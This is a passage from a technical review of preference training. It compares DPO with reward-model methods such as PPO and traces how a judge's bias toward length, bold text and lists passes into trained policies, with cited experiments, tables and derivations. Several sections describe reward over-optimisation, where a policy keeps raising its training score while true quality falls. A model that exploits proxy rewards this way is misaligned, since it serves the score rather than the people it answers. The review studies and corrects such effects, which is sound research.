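Comparing published models would have given a very different impression, but the difference may come from their training data and have nothing to do with DPO. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed the bold formatting from 200 answers and had several models score both versions. Three explicit reward models scored the bold version higher in 77.5 to 98 per cent of pairs, while the implicit reward of Zephyr, a model trained with DPO, did so in only 37.5 per cent. These models had learned from different data, and in Zephyr's training pairs bold text was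 rare and hardly more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones.

### When a model is too limited for its labels

The ideal case also assumed that the reward model could represent the judge's scores and that the policy could represent the best behaviour under those scores. Shi and colleagues analyse what happens when one of these assumptions fails, still with unlimited data. If only the policy is too limited, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. It learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy the model can represent, whereas DPO uses the policy's limited capacity to match differences between pairs. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as the two-stage method because it doesn't use the reward model's faulty scores.

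They tested both predictions on GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, using a version of DPO that samples fresh answers. The two-stage method did better when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they trained only the last layers of the reward model.

In these results, doing better means earning a higher true reward. But when the judge is biased, a method that reproduces the labels more accurately also reproduces more of the judge's bonus for the biased feature. A limited model can also learn the bias, because bold text is much easier to detect than an error in a proof. If a model can represent the formatting but not the reasoning, it will reward the formatting for whatever quality usually accompanies it.

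*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect leakage. It studies policies whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of fixed features, some relevant to quality and some not. DPO can put weight on an irrelevant feature because winning responses have more of it on average, or because it correlates with a relevant feature. Both causes come from the distribution of the training pairs, so adding more pairs from the same source does not remove them, even if the judge is fair. The proposed remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in irrelevant features, with the winner chosen at random. Ties help only if developers can change the irrelevant feature without changing the quality.

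Leakage should affect both methods in the same way, because for a policy this simple, the DPO loss is identical to the loss of a reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of the same features. Shi and colleagues also find no difference in how much data the two methods need in this case.

They do find a difference when the policy writes token by token. In their example, an answer has two tokens and the reward depends on only k of d features. With n pairs, the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to (k log d)/n, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d/n. If ten of a thousand features matter, k log d is about 69, so DPO would need roughly fourteen times as many pairs for the same error, leaving constants aside. DPO's target is more complicated because the right probability for the first token depends on both the reward and how the reference model is likely to continue.

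The example relies on an estimator designed to look for a few relevant features, and Razin and colleagues object that it fits one particular reward. But in experiments with ordinary training on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, Shi and colleagues also found that the explicit reward model was more accurate when data were scarce. This advantage becomes a drawback when the labels carry a judge's bias. A bonus for bold text, for example, depends on a single feature, so a reward model could learn it from few examples.

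### Pairs with only one verdict

In the ideal case, training on labels from a judge that picks the longer of two equally good answers 62 per cent of the time produces scores that differ by 0.5. But a typical training file contains each pair once, with one winner, so the observed rate for that pair is 100 per cent. No finite difference in scores gives a probability of 100 per cent, and the loss keeps falling as the difference grows.

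Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that, for any β above zero, every policy that minimises the DPO loss makes the chosen answer infinitely more likely than the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The proof assumes that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set the probability of each answer separately. A larger β can slow the approach to this end point but does not change it.

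An explicit reward model minimises the same loss, so its scores could also grow without limit. In practice, developers stop its training early, so the scores stay finite, and the second stage balances them against the KL penalty. If the scores of two answers differ by 3 and β is 0.1, the ideal policy changes their log-odds by 30 and no more. In DPO, the policy's own log-ratio grows during training, and there is no second stage in which β could limit it.

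This does not mean that DPO simply exaggerates the judge's bias. If the judge chose the longer answer in 62 of a hundred equally good pairs, a policy that memorises all the verdicts assigns probability 1 to the longer answer winning in those 62 pairs and to the shorter answer winning in the other 38. The average preference of 0.5 then no longer describes any single pair. How the policy responds to a new prompt depends on which patterns it generalises from these preferences, which the theorem does not address.

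The DPO loss also constrains only the relative probability of the two answers in a pair. Both can become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster, and the lost probability can go to answers that appear nowhere in the data. Fisch and colleagues illustrate this with a toy policy that picks each word independently. If the two answers have the same length, DPO moves probability from the chosen answer towards a string that repeats the word whose count in the chosen answer most exceeds its count in the rejected one. If the chosen answer differs mainly in an extra "clearly", the policy drifts towards "clearly clearly clearly". Real language models take context into account, but the example shows how a small difference in wording can dominate training when two answers are otherwise alike.

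To avoid infinite targets, Fisch and colleagues put a reward model back into DPO. They train it on the preference pairs, then train the policy to reproduce its score differences by minimising

L_distill = E[ ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − [ r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂) ] )² ].

The policy trains on the same pairs as in plain DPO and generates no new answers during training. The only change is that each pair has a finite target instead of a certain winner, so the comparison isolates the effect of that change.

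The test used summaries of online posts. The researchers first trained an "oracle" reward model on human preferences and relabelled every pair with it, so that they knew the true score of any summary. They then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each. The longer summary won 20 per cent of the time in the first set, and this share rose in steps of ten points to 80 per cent in the last. The sets differed only in which pairs they contained, and every label agreed with the oracle.

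They compared six ways of training a small version of Google's PaLM 2:

- Plain DPO.
- Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant that aims for the same finite margin on every pair.
- DPO with an extra KL penalty that keeps the policy from abandoning answers the reference model would give.
- Distillation from one reward model.
- Distillation from one reward model with the extra penalty.
- Distillation from five reward models with the extra penalty. The five learned from subsets in which the longer summary won 20, 40, 50, 60 or 80 per cent of the time, and the policy followed whichever of them already matched it best.

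The measure of success was the oracle's average score for the policy's summaries, compared with its score for the model before preference training.

| Longer summary wins | Best method | Plain DPO and IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 50% of pairs | Usually distillation from five reward models | Significantly worse than all three distilled versions |
| 60% of pairs | No winner singled out | No significant difference singled out |
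| 70 to 80% of pairs | Distillation from one reward model | Significantly worse than the best method |

All the methods improved on the starting model at every level. The extra penalty without distillation did no better than the distilled versions, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the finite targets. Using five reward models also helped because, when the training set favoured short summaries, the policy often matched a reward model that had learned mostly from long winning summaries. This in effect let the policy escape the bias of its own training set, but it works only if developers know which feature to vary and have enough pairs that go against the trend.

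The upper and lower halves of the table test different things, because the oracle itself tends to favour longer summaries, which won 61 per cent of the original pairs with a clear difference in length. A policy that learned to write long summaries from the 80 per cent set could therefore score well without resisting the bias. The sets that favour short summaries are the harder test, because their bias is opposite to the oracle's. The benefit was small on ordinary chat data without an added bias, where distillation from five reward models beat DPO in 49.7 per cent of direct comparisons and lost in 46.9 per cent.

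### Fresh answers and fixed pairs

Distillation keeps the training answers fixed, whereas PPO and GRPO can apply the reward model to answers outside the range the judge compared. Suppose the judge prefers answers with a few bold phrases but would reject one with twenty-five, and no answer in its pairs had more than five. A reward model might learn a bonus of 0.1 points per phrase and keep adding it beyond five, so that an answer with twenty-five earns 2 points more than one with five. At β = 0.1, this difference multiplies the ideal policy's odds of writing the twenty-five-phrase answer rather than the five-phrase one by about 485 million, so the policy would use far more bold text than the judge prefers.

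Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and never uses a score for the answer with twenty-five phrases, so it cannot optimise for that score. But its pairs do not rule that answer out either, because the loss leaves the policy free to move probability to answers outside the data, as a theorem by Fisch and colleagues shows. Both methods are therefore unreliable on such answers. Optimising against a reward model pushes the policy towards answers that the model overrates, whereas under DPO the policy can drift towards answers that nobody has scored.

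If developers show the new answers to the judge, it can reject those with twenty-five bold phrases, and the next round of training can teach the reward model that the judge's preference for bold text has a limit. New labels can therefore correct the reward model's faulty extrapolation, but not the judge's own bias toward five bold phrases, because every new batch of labels contains that bias.

In each round of iterative DPO, the current policy writes several fresh answers to each prompt, a scorer ranks them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. In Shi and colleagues' theoretical analysis, the two-stage method and offline DPO perform equally well if the reward model and the policy have the same limitations, but DPO with fresh answers can beat both. A limited model has to make mistakes somewhere, and fresh answers can move those mistakes away from the text that the policy actually writes.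 If only the policy is too limited, however, DPO still does worse than the two-stage method, even with fresh answers.

The source of the answers matters for offline DPO too. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares pairs from two models, where one model always supplies the chosen answer, with pairs from a larger pool of models and an external judge. The prompts and the difference in quality were the same, but the rewards during training differed substantially. The proposed explanation is that DPO learned to recognise which model had written an answer. When one model always supplies the chosen answer, any of its habits predicts the choice as well as quality does. With a pool of models, each model's habits appear in both chosen and rejected answers, so they are a less reliable shortcut. A reward model trained on the two-model pairs could presumably learn the same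 shortcut.

Iterative DPO also needs a scorer for each round. This can be the original judge, an explicit reward model trained on the judge's earlier verdicts, or the implicit reward of the policy itself. Lin and colleagues compared the last two on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, measuring its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. After ordinary DPO the win rate was 10.1 per cent. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9 per cent with the explicit reward model and to 11.1 per cent with the implicit reward. This fits their finding that explicit reward models generalise better to new answers, but the win rate doesn't show which biases the rounds added.

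Repeated rounds can strengthen a bias even if nothing goes wrong. Many versions of iterative DPO replace the reference model with the latest policy after each round. Under the ideal conditions, one round multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales. If the reward stays the same, K rounds give

π_K(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( K · r(y)/β ),

which is the policy that a single round would reach with the penalty β/K. With the 62 per cent judge and β = 1, the policy matches the judge's preference after one round, but after three rounds it writes the longer answer 82 per cent of the time. Keeping the original reference model throughout would prevent this.

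### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues traced how a bias in a few training pairs reaches the final policy. They started with UltraFeedback pairs that had a clear difference in score and removed every pair containing the formatting under study, either bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen answer had the formatting and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B on each mixture and tested it on 200 matched pairs per format.

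| Added biased pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The starting set had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7 per cent is at most about 500 pairs. That was enough for the reward model to prefer bold text in 88 per cent of the tests. The filtering made this easier because it left no pairs in which a formatted answer lost, so nothing in the data contradicted the added pairs. In an ordinary data set, where plain answers sometimes beat formatted ones, the same number of biased pairs would probably have less effect.

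The percentages also measure how consistently the reward model favours the formatting, not how strongly. A reward model that adds a hundredth of a point for bold text would score 100 per cent on matched pairs, but that bonus would rarely lift a worse answer above a better one. Best-of-N selection shows the strength better. Zhang and colleagues used the reward model trained on both kinds of biased pairs to select from answers by Llama 3 8B. As the number of candidates grew from 1 to 256, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent, and the share with lists from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent. With 256 candidates, a reward model that scored answers mainly on formatting would have selected a formatted answer almost every time, so differences in content evidently still decided most of the choices.

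Training the policy had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues switched to a version of Llama 3 8B that had been trained to follow instructions but not on preferences, because it used much less formatting. They trained it in three ways with the same biased reward model and the same 60,000 prompts. Offline DPO used all the prompts at once, iterative DPO used them in three rounds of 20,000, and PPO sampled new answers throughout training. The last column gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

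| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |

The experiment compares offline DPO, which trains on a fixed set of answers from the starting model, with iterative DPO, which trains on new answers generated each round. It does not compare explicit and implicit rewards, because the explicit reward model labelled the pairs for both. Iterative DPO amplified both biases more. After its first round, it had used 20,000 prompts and showed about as much formatting as offline DPO did after 60,000, so more pairs from the starting model added little.

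The gap between the methods is much wider for bold text than for lists, and a simple calculation suggests this is because the starting model rarely used bold text. The DPO runs drew five answers to each prompt and paired the best with the worst. If 0.4 per cent of answers contain bold text, only about 2 per cent of prompts produce at least one bold answer among the five, so offline DPO had few chances to learn to favour bold text. Once the share reaches 4.2 per cent, about 19 per cent of prompts produce one, and the next round has roughly ten times as many useful comparisons. Lists were already common at the start, so offline DPO could learn to favour them from its fixed pairs, and it finished only two points behind PPO. If this explanation is right, offline DPO gives some protection against a bias towards features the starting model rarely produces, but little against a bias towards features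 it already uses.

Fresh answers may not explain the whole difference, because the penalties differed too. Iterative DPO replaced its reference model after every round, which weakens the penalty as described above. PPO started with a KL coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. Either choice would strengthen a bias even with the same answers. A cleaner experiment would give all three methods the same fixed reference model and compare them at equal KL divergence from it.

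The models with the most formatting also had the highest win rates, so the extra optimisation may have improved their answers as well as adding formatting. But the benchmark can't separate the two effects, because its judge is a version of GPT-4 and may itself favour formatting. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis of earlier AlpacaEval comparisons, 43 per cent of the answers GPT-4 preferred contained bold text, against 17 per cent of those it rejected.

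## How length preference grows in each method

A policy can learn to write longer answers because the labels favour length, or because the training method adds a preference for length that the labels don't contain. Both causes have the same effect, so only comparisons that hold the labels or the method fixed can tell them apart.

### How often the longer answer wins

When a model labels the data, longer answers win slightly more often than shorter ones. *PIKA* (2025), which uses a reward model to label its training data, analyses 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The chosen answers averaged 5,343 characters, 7.5 per cent more than the rejected ones, which averaged 4,969. The longest candidate won on 30.8 per cent of prompts, compared with about 20 per cent if the choices were unrelated to length.

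UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, looks similar. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) took two subsets of 27,000 pairs each from its 61,000 pairs, one where the longer answer always won and one where the shorter answer always won. Since the shorter answer won at least 27,000 pairs, the longer answer can have won at most about 56 per cent of the full set.

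Longer answers also tend to win when the labels come from other sources. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the longer answer won 55.7 per cent of pairs in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open questions, and 59.6 per cent in a Stack Exchange data set labelled by upvotes. The figure was 63.1 per cent in RLCD, which has no judge. Instead, a model writes one answer under a helpful instruction and one under an unhelpful one, and the instruction decides the label. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports average lengths for two data sets with human labels. Winning answers were 5 per cent longer than losing ones in Anthropic's dialogues (79.6 against 75.7 tokens) and 8 per cent longer in a set of Reddit summaries (37.9 against 35.2).

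By these measures, AI labels favour length no more than human labels do. But the data sets contain different prompts and answers, so the figures can't be used to rank the labellers. They also don't show how often the longer answer was better.

### Length and information

Longer answers often contain more of what a reader wants, so Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, split an answer's perceived quality into two parts. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it tends to rise with length. They measure it by the answer's conditional entropy given the prompt.

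They tested this by asking GPT-4 to answer the same questions in different styles and then to compare each version with its ordinary answers. Answers pasted three times in a row, which tripled their length without adding information, lost more often than they won. So did answers of about the ordinary length that were filled with unrelated detail. Answers won 16.0 per cent of comparisons when the instruction asked only for concise answers and 65.8 per cent when it asked for detailed ones.

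Human evaluators who made the same comparisons preferred the concise answers 10.8 per cent of the time and the detailed ones 61.6 per cent. Going from concise to detailed answers raised the win rate by about 50 points with GPT-4 and 51 with people. GPT-4's preference for length on this test was about as strong as people's, so most of it was not specific to language models.

The preference for more information could still be a bias that people share, because information mass includes information that nobody asked for. When one prompt asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a long discussion, while the human voters preferred the short reply. In the biased Bradley-Terry model, the useful part of the extra information belongs in the true quality r*, and the rest belongs in the bias b. The decomposition that includes information mass helps explain why longer answers win, but it doesn't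 give the value of b.

### How a reward model comes to track length

Singhal and colleagues did the original study of how a preference for length passes through a reward model. They trained reward models from Llama 7B on the three data sets above, then used each reward model to train a policy with PPO. To measure the reward models' reliance on length, they sampled eight answers to each prompt and correlated length with reward within each set. They also trained policies with DPO on the same data. The lengths in the table are averages in tokens.

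| Data set | Longer answer wins | Correlation of reward with length | Length before training | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 | 230 | 164 |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 | 257 | 248 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 | 94 | 68 |

WebGPT's labels favour longer answers the least, but its reward model's scores correlate with length the most. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's score difference for every training pair over several passes through the data. Most differences stayed close to zero, so the reward model could barely separate the two answers. Its confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, and its confident mistakes were overwhelmingly on pairs where the shorter answer was labelled better. The labels contained few signs of quality that the reward model could learn, so it mostly learned to score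 longer answers higher.

Removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every length gap lowered the correlation to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack Exchange, so the earlier correlation on those two data sets came from the imbalance in the labels. On WebGPT the reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, little better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing, so something other than the win counts must have kept it high, perhaps features of helpful answers that usually come with length.

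### From the reward to longer answers

PPO more than doubled the length of the WebGPT policy's answers. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Within these bands, only 2 per cent of the gain remained on WebGPT and 27 per cent on RLCD. On Stack Exchange 53 per cent remained, but the answers there had little room to grow because they were close to the 256-token limit before training.

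Singhal and colleagues next discarded the reward model and rewarded length directly, using 1 − |length/L − 1| with a fixed target L. The resulting WebGPT policy won 56 per cent of comparisons with the starting model, against 58 per cent for ordinary PPO. On RLCD the figures were 64 and 63 per cent. OpenAI models served as the judges, so a bias towards longer answers may explain part of this result. It can't explain all of it, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model gave longer answers than the length reward did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48 per cent of the time. They suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to add description to reach the target.

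Two further runs test whether PPO lengthens answers by itself. In the first, the reward model was trained on harmlessness labels and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. PPO did not make the answers longer. In the second, which used the balanced Stack Exchange labels, PPO shortened the average answer from 203 to 148 tokens. Since only the labels had changed, these results are good evidence that changes in length under PPO come mainly from the length preference in the reward. With the balanced RLCD labels, where the reward still correlated with length, answers grew from 59 to 82 tokens.

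Best-of-N selection also produces longer answers because of the same correlation between length and reward. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the highest-reward answer of 64 is on average about 2.3ρ standard deviations longer than a typical one. That is about 1.7 standard deviations for a correlation of 0.72 and 0.2 for a correlation of 0.10.

### Reward models from 2025 and 2026

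The lower figure is closer to those for current reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, including the leader of the RewardBench 2 benchmark and an older model based on DeBERTa. Among 64 candidate answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.10 in absolute value. On school maths questions it averaged 0.08.

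Fein and colleagues also ran a controlled test on the maths questions. Each reward model compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with a correct one, which was either concise (171 words) or padded (477 words) but gave the same solution. An unbiased model would pick the correct answer equally often in both cases, but none of the five did. The DeBERTa model picked the correct answer far more often when it was padded, while several of the newer models picked it less often when it was padded. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

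A correlation across different prompts can hide this reversal. One of the overcorrected models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, still had a correlation of 0.27 between reward and length over all of RewardBench 2, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. This correlation rises if better answers are longer, or if prompts that need long answers get high scores. The correlation of 0.31 that *PIKA* reports also pools prompts, so it is weak evidence of bias. A policy trained with one of the overcorrected models might learn to write shorter solutions than it should, but Fein and colleagues did not train policies to check.

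### DPO answers outgrow their training data

Policies trained with DPO can write answers far longer than those in their training data, even though DPO has no reward model to exploit. Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the Anthropic dialogues and the Reddit summaries. The winning answers were only 5 to 8 per cent longer than the losing ones, but the trained policies wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of β produced longer answers. On the dialogues with β = 0.1, answers reached almost twice the starting model's length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The policy's win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at the same point.

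Larger models show the effect too. Hu and colleagues found that answers from Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters were 39, 44 and 45 per cent longer after DPO. The gain in win rate shrank when they compared each answer with a reference answer of similar length, falling from 8.3 to 7.0 points for the 70-billion-parameter model.

Neither study shows whether the labels or DPO caused the growth, because neither includes a run on labels without a length preference. A doubling of length isn't enough to show that the method caused it, since a small β magnifies even a mild preference in both methods.

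Park and colleagues propose a more specific explanation, that the implicit reward extrapolates badly to answers unlike those in the training data. Length explained almost none of the variation in implicit reward on answers from the training data, but 30 to 46 per cent on answers that the trained policy wrote.

That contrast can also arise without any preference for length. Suppose the reference model chooses between two equally good words with equal probability at every step, while the trained policy picks the first word 80 per cent of the time and ends its answers exactly as before. Each token in the policy's own answers then adds 0.19 to the log-ratio on average, and each token in the reference model's answers subtracts 0.22. With β = 0.1, the policy's own answers have an average implicit reward of 1.9 at 100 tokens and 3.9 at 200 tokens, although training has not made its answers any longer.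 The doubling in length that Park and colleagues observed is therefore firmer evidence of a length preference than the correlation they use to explain it.

The contrast does illustrate a general problem with measuring a length preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that how much a reward relies on a feature depends on both the reward and the answers used to measure it. An explicit or implicit reward that looks neutral on a benchmark's answers may not be neutral on the answers a policy writes after training.

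### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Length growth is one case of over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps improving on its training objective while its real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation of reward models by using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. Both reinforcement learning and best-of-N lowered the gold-standard score when they optimised the learned reward too far.

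Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in DPO and two related methods. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using seven values of β. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rate with GPT-4 as judge first rose and then fell. The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted well:

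win rate ≈ d( a − c·log d ), where d = √KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

and a and c are fitted constants. If both are positive, the curve peaks at d = e^(a/c − 1) and declines beyond it. Policies with a weak KL penalty reached their best win rate after only a quarter of the data.

When Rafailov and colleagues regressed the log-ratio of each policy's answers on their length, length explained a larger share of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. It also explained more when the policy had stayed close to the reference model. They hypothesise that a model learns simple features first when its capacity is limited or it is kept close to the reference model. Because this regression also uses the policy's own answers, the effect in the two-word example may inflate the share explained by length, but that effect doesn't obviously explain why the share is larger in smaller models.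 Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, likewise found that DPO was less sensitive to length in more capable models.

Over-optimisation persisted when Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the loss, so length can't be its only cause. They attribute it to the DPO loss leaving the policy free to favour answers outside the data. For example, if a judge prefers answer A to B in one pair and B to A in another, the loss is equally low whether the policy splits its probability between A and B or gives nearly all of it to an unseen answer C. No label counts against C, even if it is longer than every answer in the data.

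### A reward that adds up tokens

The DPO loss may also favour longer answers because its implicit reward is a sum over tokens, which has more terms when the answer is longer.

To see what this does to training, we need the gradient of the loss for one pair, which shows how strongly a training step pushes on each answer. Lu and colleagues write it in a form equivalent to

∇L = −β · σ(−Δ) · [ Σ_t ∇log π(y⁺_t) − Σ_t ∇log π(y⁻_t) ].

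Here Δ is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Each sum runs over the tokens of one answer, and each token's probability depends on the text before it. As in the reward-model update, the weight σ(−Δ) shrinks as Δ grows during training.

Liu and colleagues argue for a much stronger effect. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two complete answers and find that the sensitivities have the ratio

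|∂L/∂π(y⁺)| / |∂L/∂π(y⁻)| = π(y⁻) / π(y⁺).

DPO pushes the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers with equal strength, βσ(−Δ), in opposite directions, whatever the answers' lengths. Some researchers conclude instead that it pushes hard towards a long chosen answer and neglects a short one. They compare the derivatives of the loss with respect to each answer's probability, and the derivative is larger for the less probable answer. That is nearly always the longer one, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. If every token has probability 0.5, the ratio of the derivatives for a 200-token chosen answer and a 20-token rejected one is 2¹⁸⁰, or about 10⁵⁴. But training adjusts the model's parameters, and a given parameter change alters a small probability by a proportionally small amount, which cancels the ratio exactly.

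The remaining factor is the number of tokens. When a 200-token answer beats a 20-token one, the gradient contains 200 terms that raise token probabilities and 20 that lower them. Raising a token's probability lowers the total probability of the alternatives, which include ending the answer there. When the short answer wins, 20 terms raise probabilities and 200 lower them. Liu and colleagues argue that this doesn't balance the first case, because making a long answer less likely doesn't ensure that the policy writes the short one instead.

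The weight σ(−Δ) counteracts this. Tiny changes to the probabilities of many tokens can give a long chosen answer a large Δ, after which its pair has little further influence on training. In Lu and colleagues' formula, a larger Δ means a smaller weight, although they write that such overestimated rewards contribute more to the gradient. The algebra shows that length affects DPO training, but not whether it makes answers longer overall.

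### Training on pairs split by length

Lu and colleagues tested the effect by training Tulu 2 13B on each of the two UltraFeedback subsets and on the whole data set. For each, they used both ordinary DPO and a modified loss that samples the same number of tokens from both answers. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks covering maths, instruction following, knowledge and reasoning. The model scored 49.7 before preference training.

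| Training pairs | Ordinary DPO | Equal token counts |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer always wins | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Shorter answer always wins | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

Comparing the two losses on the same pairs isolates the effect of the loss, which comparing different subsets cannot do because their pairs may differ in more than length. Equalising token counts prevented nearly all the drop in scores when the shorter answer always won, but made almost no difference when the longer answer always won. The drop was mostly in instruction following, where ordinary DPO on the short-answer subset cut the score from 37 to 6 per cent. Lu and colleagues do not report answer lengths for the subset runs, so these results show that the loss is sensitive to length, but not that it lengthens answers.

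On the full UltraFeedback data set, ordinary DPO raised the Tulu model's average answer from 262 to 372 tokens, and DPO with equal token counts raised it to 339. Unequal token counts thus account for about 30 per cent of the growth in this comparison, and the rest came from the labels or some other effect of training. The split differs greatly between data sets. With Pythia 2.8B, equalising the counts cut the average answer from 250 to 113 tokens on the full Anthropic dialogue set but raised it from 54 to 70 on the full Reddit summary set.

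Length growth also depends on the starting model. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 421 tokens per answer before DPO on UltraFeedback and 422 afterwards, while the same labels and loss lengthened Tulu's answers by 42 per cent. Llama had already been through preference training and its answers were already long, which may have left little to gain from more length.

### The same labels under both methods

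In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, answers on WebGPT grew by 130 per cent under PPO and 64 per cent under DPO, and answers on RLCD grew by 59 and 15 per cent. Growth on Stack Exchange was nearly equal, but both policies had reached the length limit. These results suggest that the sum over tokens is not the main cause of length growth. If it were, DPO should lengthen answers more than PPO does on the same labels.

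This is the closest comparison of the two methods, but it doesn't settle which one amplifies length more because, as in Zhang and colleagues' formatting experiment, the policies may have moved different distances from the starting model. Fisch and colleagues' experiment with different shares of longer winners controls the labels better, but its outcome is a quality score, not summary length. Singhal and colleagues used the balanced Stack Exchange labels only with PPO, whose answers became shorter. Training DPO on the same labels would be a good test of whether it adds length of its own.

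## Methods that correct for length

A policy's answers can grow because the judge rewards length or because the DPO loss responds to the number of tokens, and researchers have proposed corrections for both causes. The two kinds of correction are easy to confuse because both shorten answers. Suppose a judge always picks the longer of two equally good answers. If developers change the DPO loss so that it counts the same number of tokens in each, the policy still trains on labels that favour the longer one, and it can still learn to write long answers. Removing the judge's bias requires changing what the labels or scores reward, so that the policy learns r* instead of r* + bφ.

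A corrected reward model can help both PPO, which can optimise its scores, and DPO, which can train on pairs it has labelled. A change to the DPO loss helps only DPO.

### Length-controlled win rates

Most of the evidence on these corrections comes from AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. A regression estimates how much the verdicts depend on the model, the instruction and the difference in length. The length-controlled win rate is the win rate this regression predicts if the two models' answers were equally long. For example, if a model wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and the regression shows that its whole advantage is due to longer answers, its length-controlled win rate is 50 per cent.

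The adjustment makes the benchmark harder to game. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports how much a model's win rate changes when the prompt asks for concise or verbose answers. Its measure of this variation is 27.9 per cent for the raw win rate and 11.0 per cent for the length-controlled one. The adjusted ranking of models also agrees better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The correlation rises from 0.927 to 0.975 on an early version of the human ranking, and from 0.944 to 0.953 on a later version with more models.

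But the regression treats the whole effect of length as bias, although some of it reflects information that readers want. It also leaves the judge's other biases in place. If the judge that evaluates a policy favours the same formatting or phrasing as the judge that labelled the training data, a policy that has learned to produce them will score well at any length. Liu and colleagues tested their correction in this situation, with GPT-4 labelling the training pairs, one version of GPT-4 Turbo writing the baseline answers, and another judging the results. Length-controlled win rates are therefore better evidence that a policy has stopped gaining from length than that its answers have improved.

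### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

The simplest correction takes a fixed amount off the reward for each token or character:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − α|y|,

where |y| is the answer's length. If the reward model has learned r* + b|y|, setting α equal to b removes the bias exactly. Any other value leaves a bonus of (b − α)|y|, which favours short answers if α is too large. The method therefore assumes that each extra token earns the same bonus on every prompt, and that developers know the size of that bonus on their reward model's own scale.

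Huang and colleagues applied a penalty of 0.001 points per character to 33 public reward models. Average accuracy on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, rose by 2.18 points, though the worst-affected model lost 1.76. They also used eight reward models to rank 184 language models, with the same penalty. It had no effect on Eurus-RM-7B, whose win rates varied by 37.8 per cent on the gaming measure both before and after. It was far too strong for InternLM2-7B-reward, whose correlation with the later human ranking fell from 0.905 to 0.641. Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to the different scales of the models' scores, so a penalty that suits one reward model may not suit another.

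### Estimating the bonus from the scores

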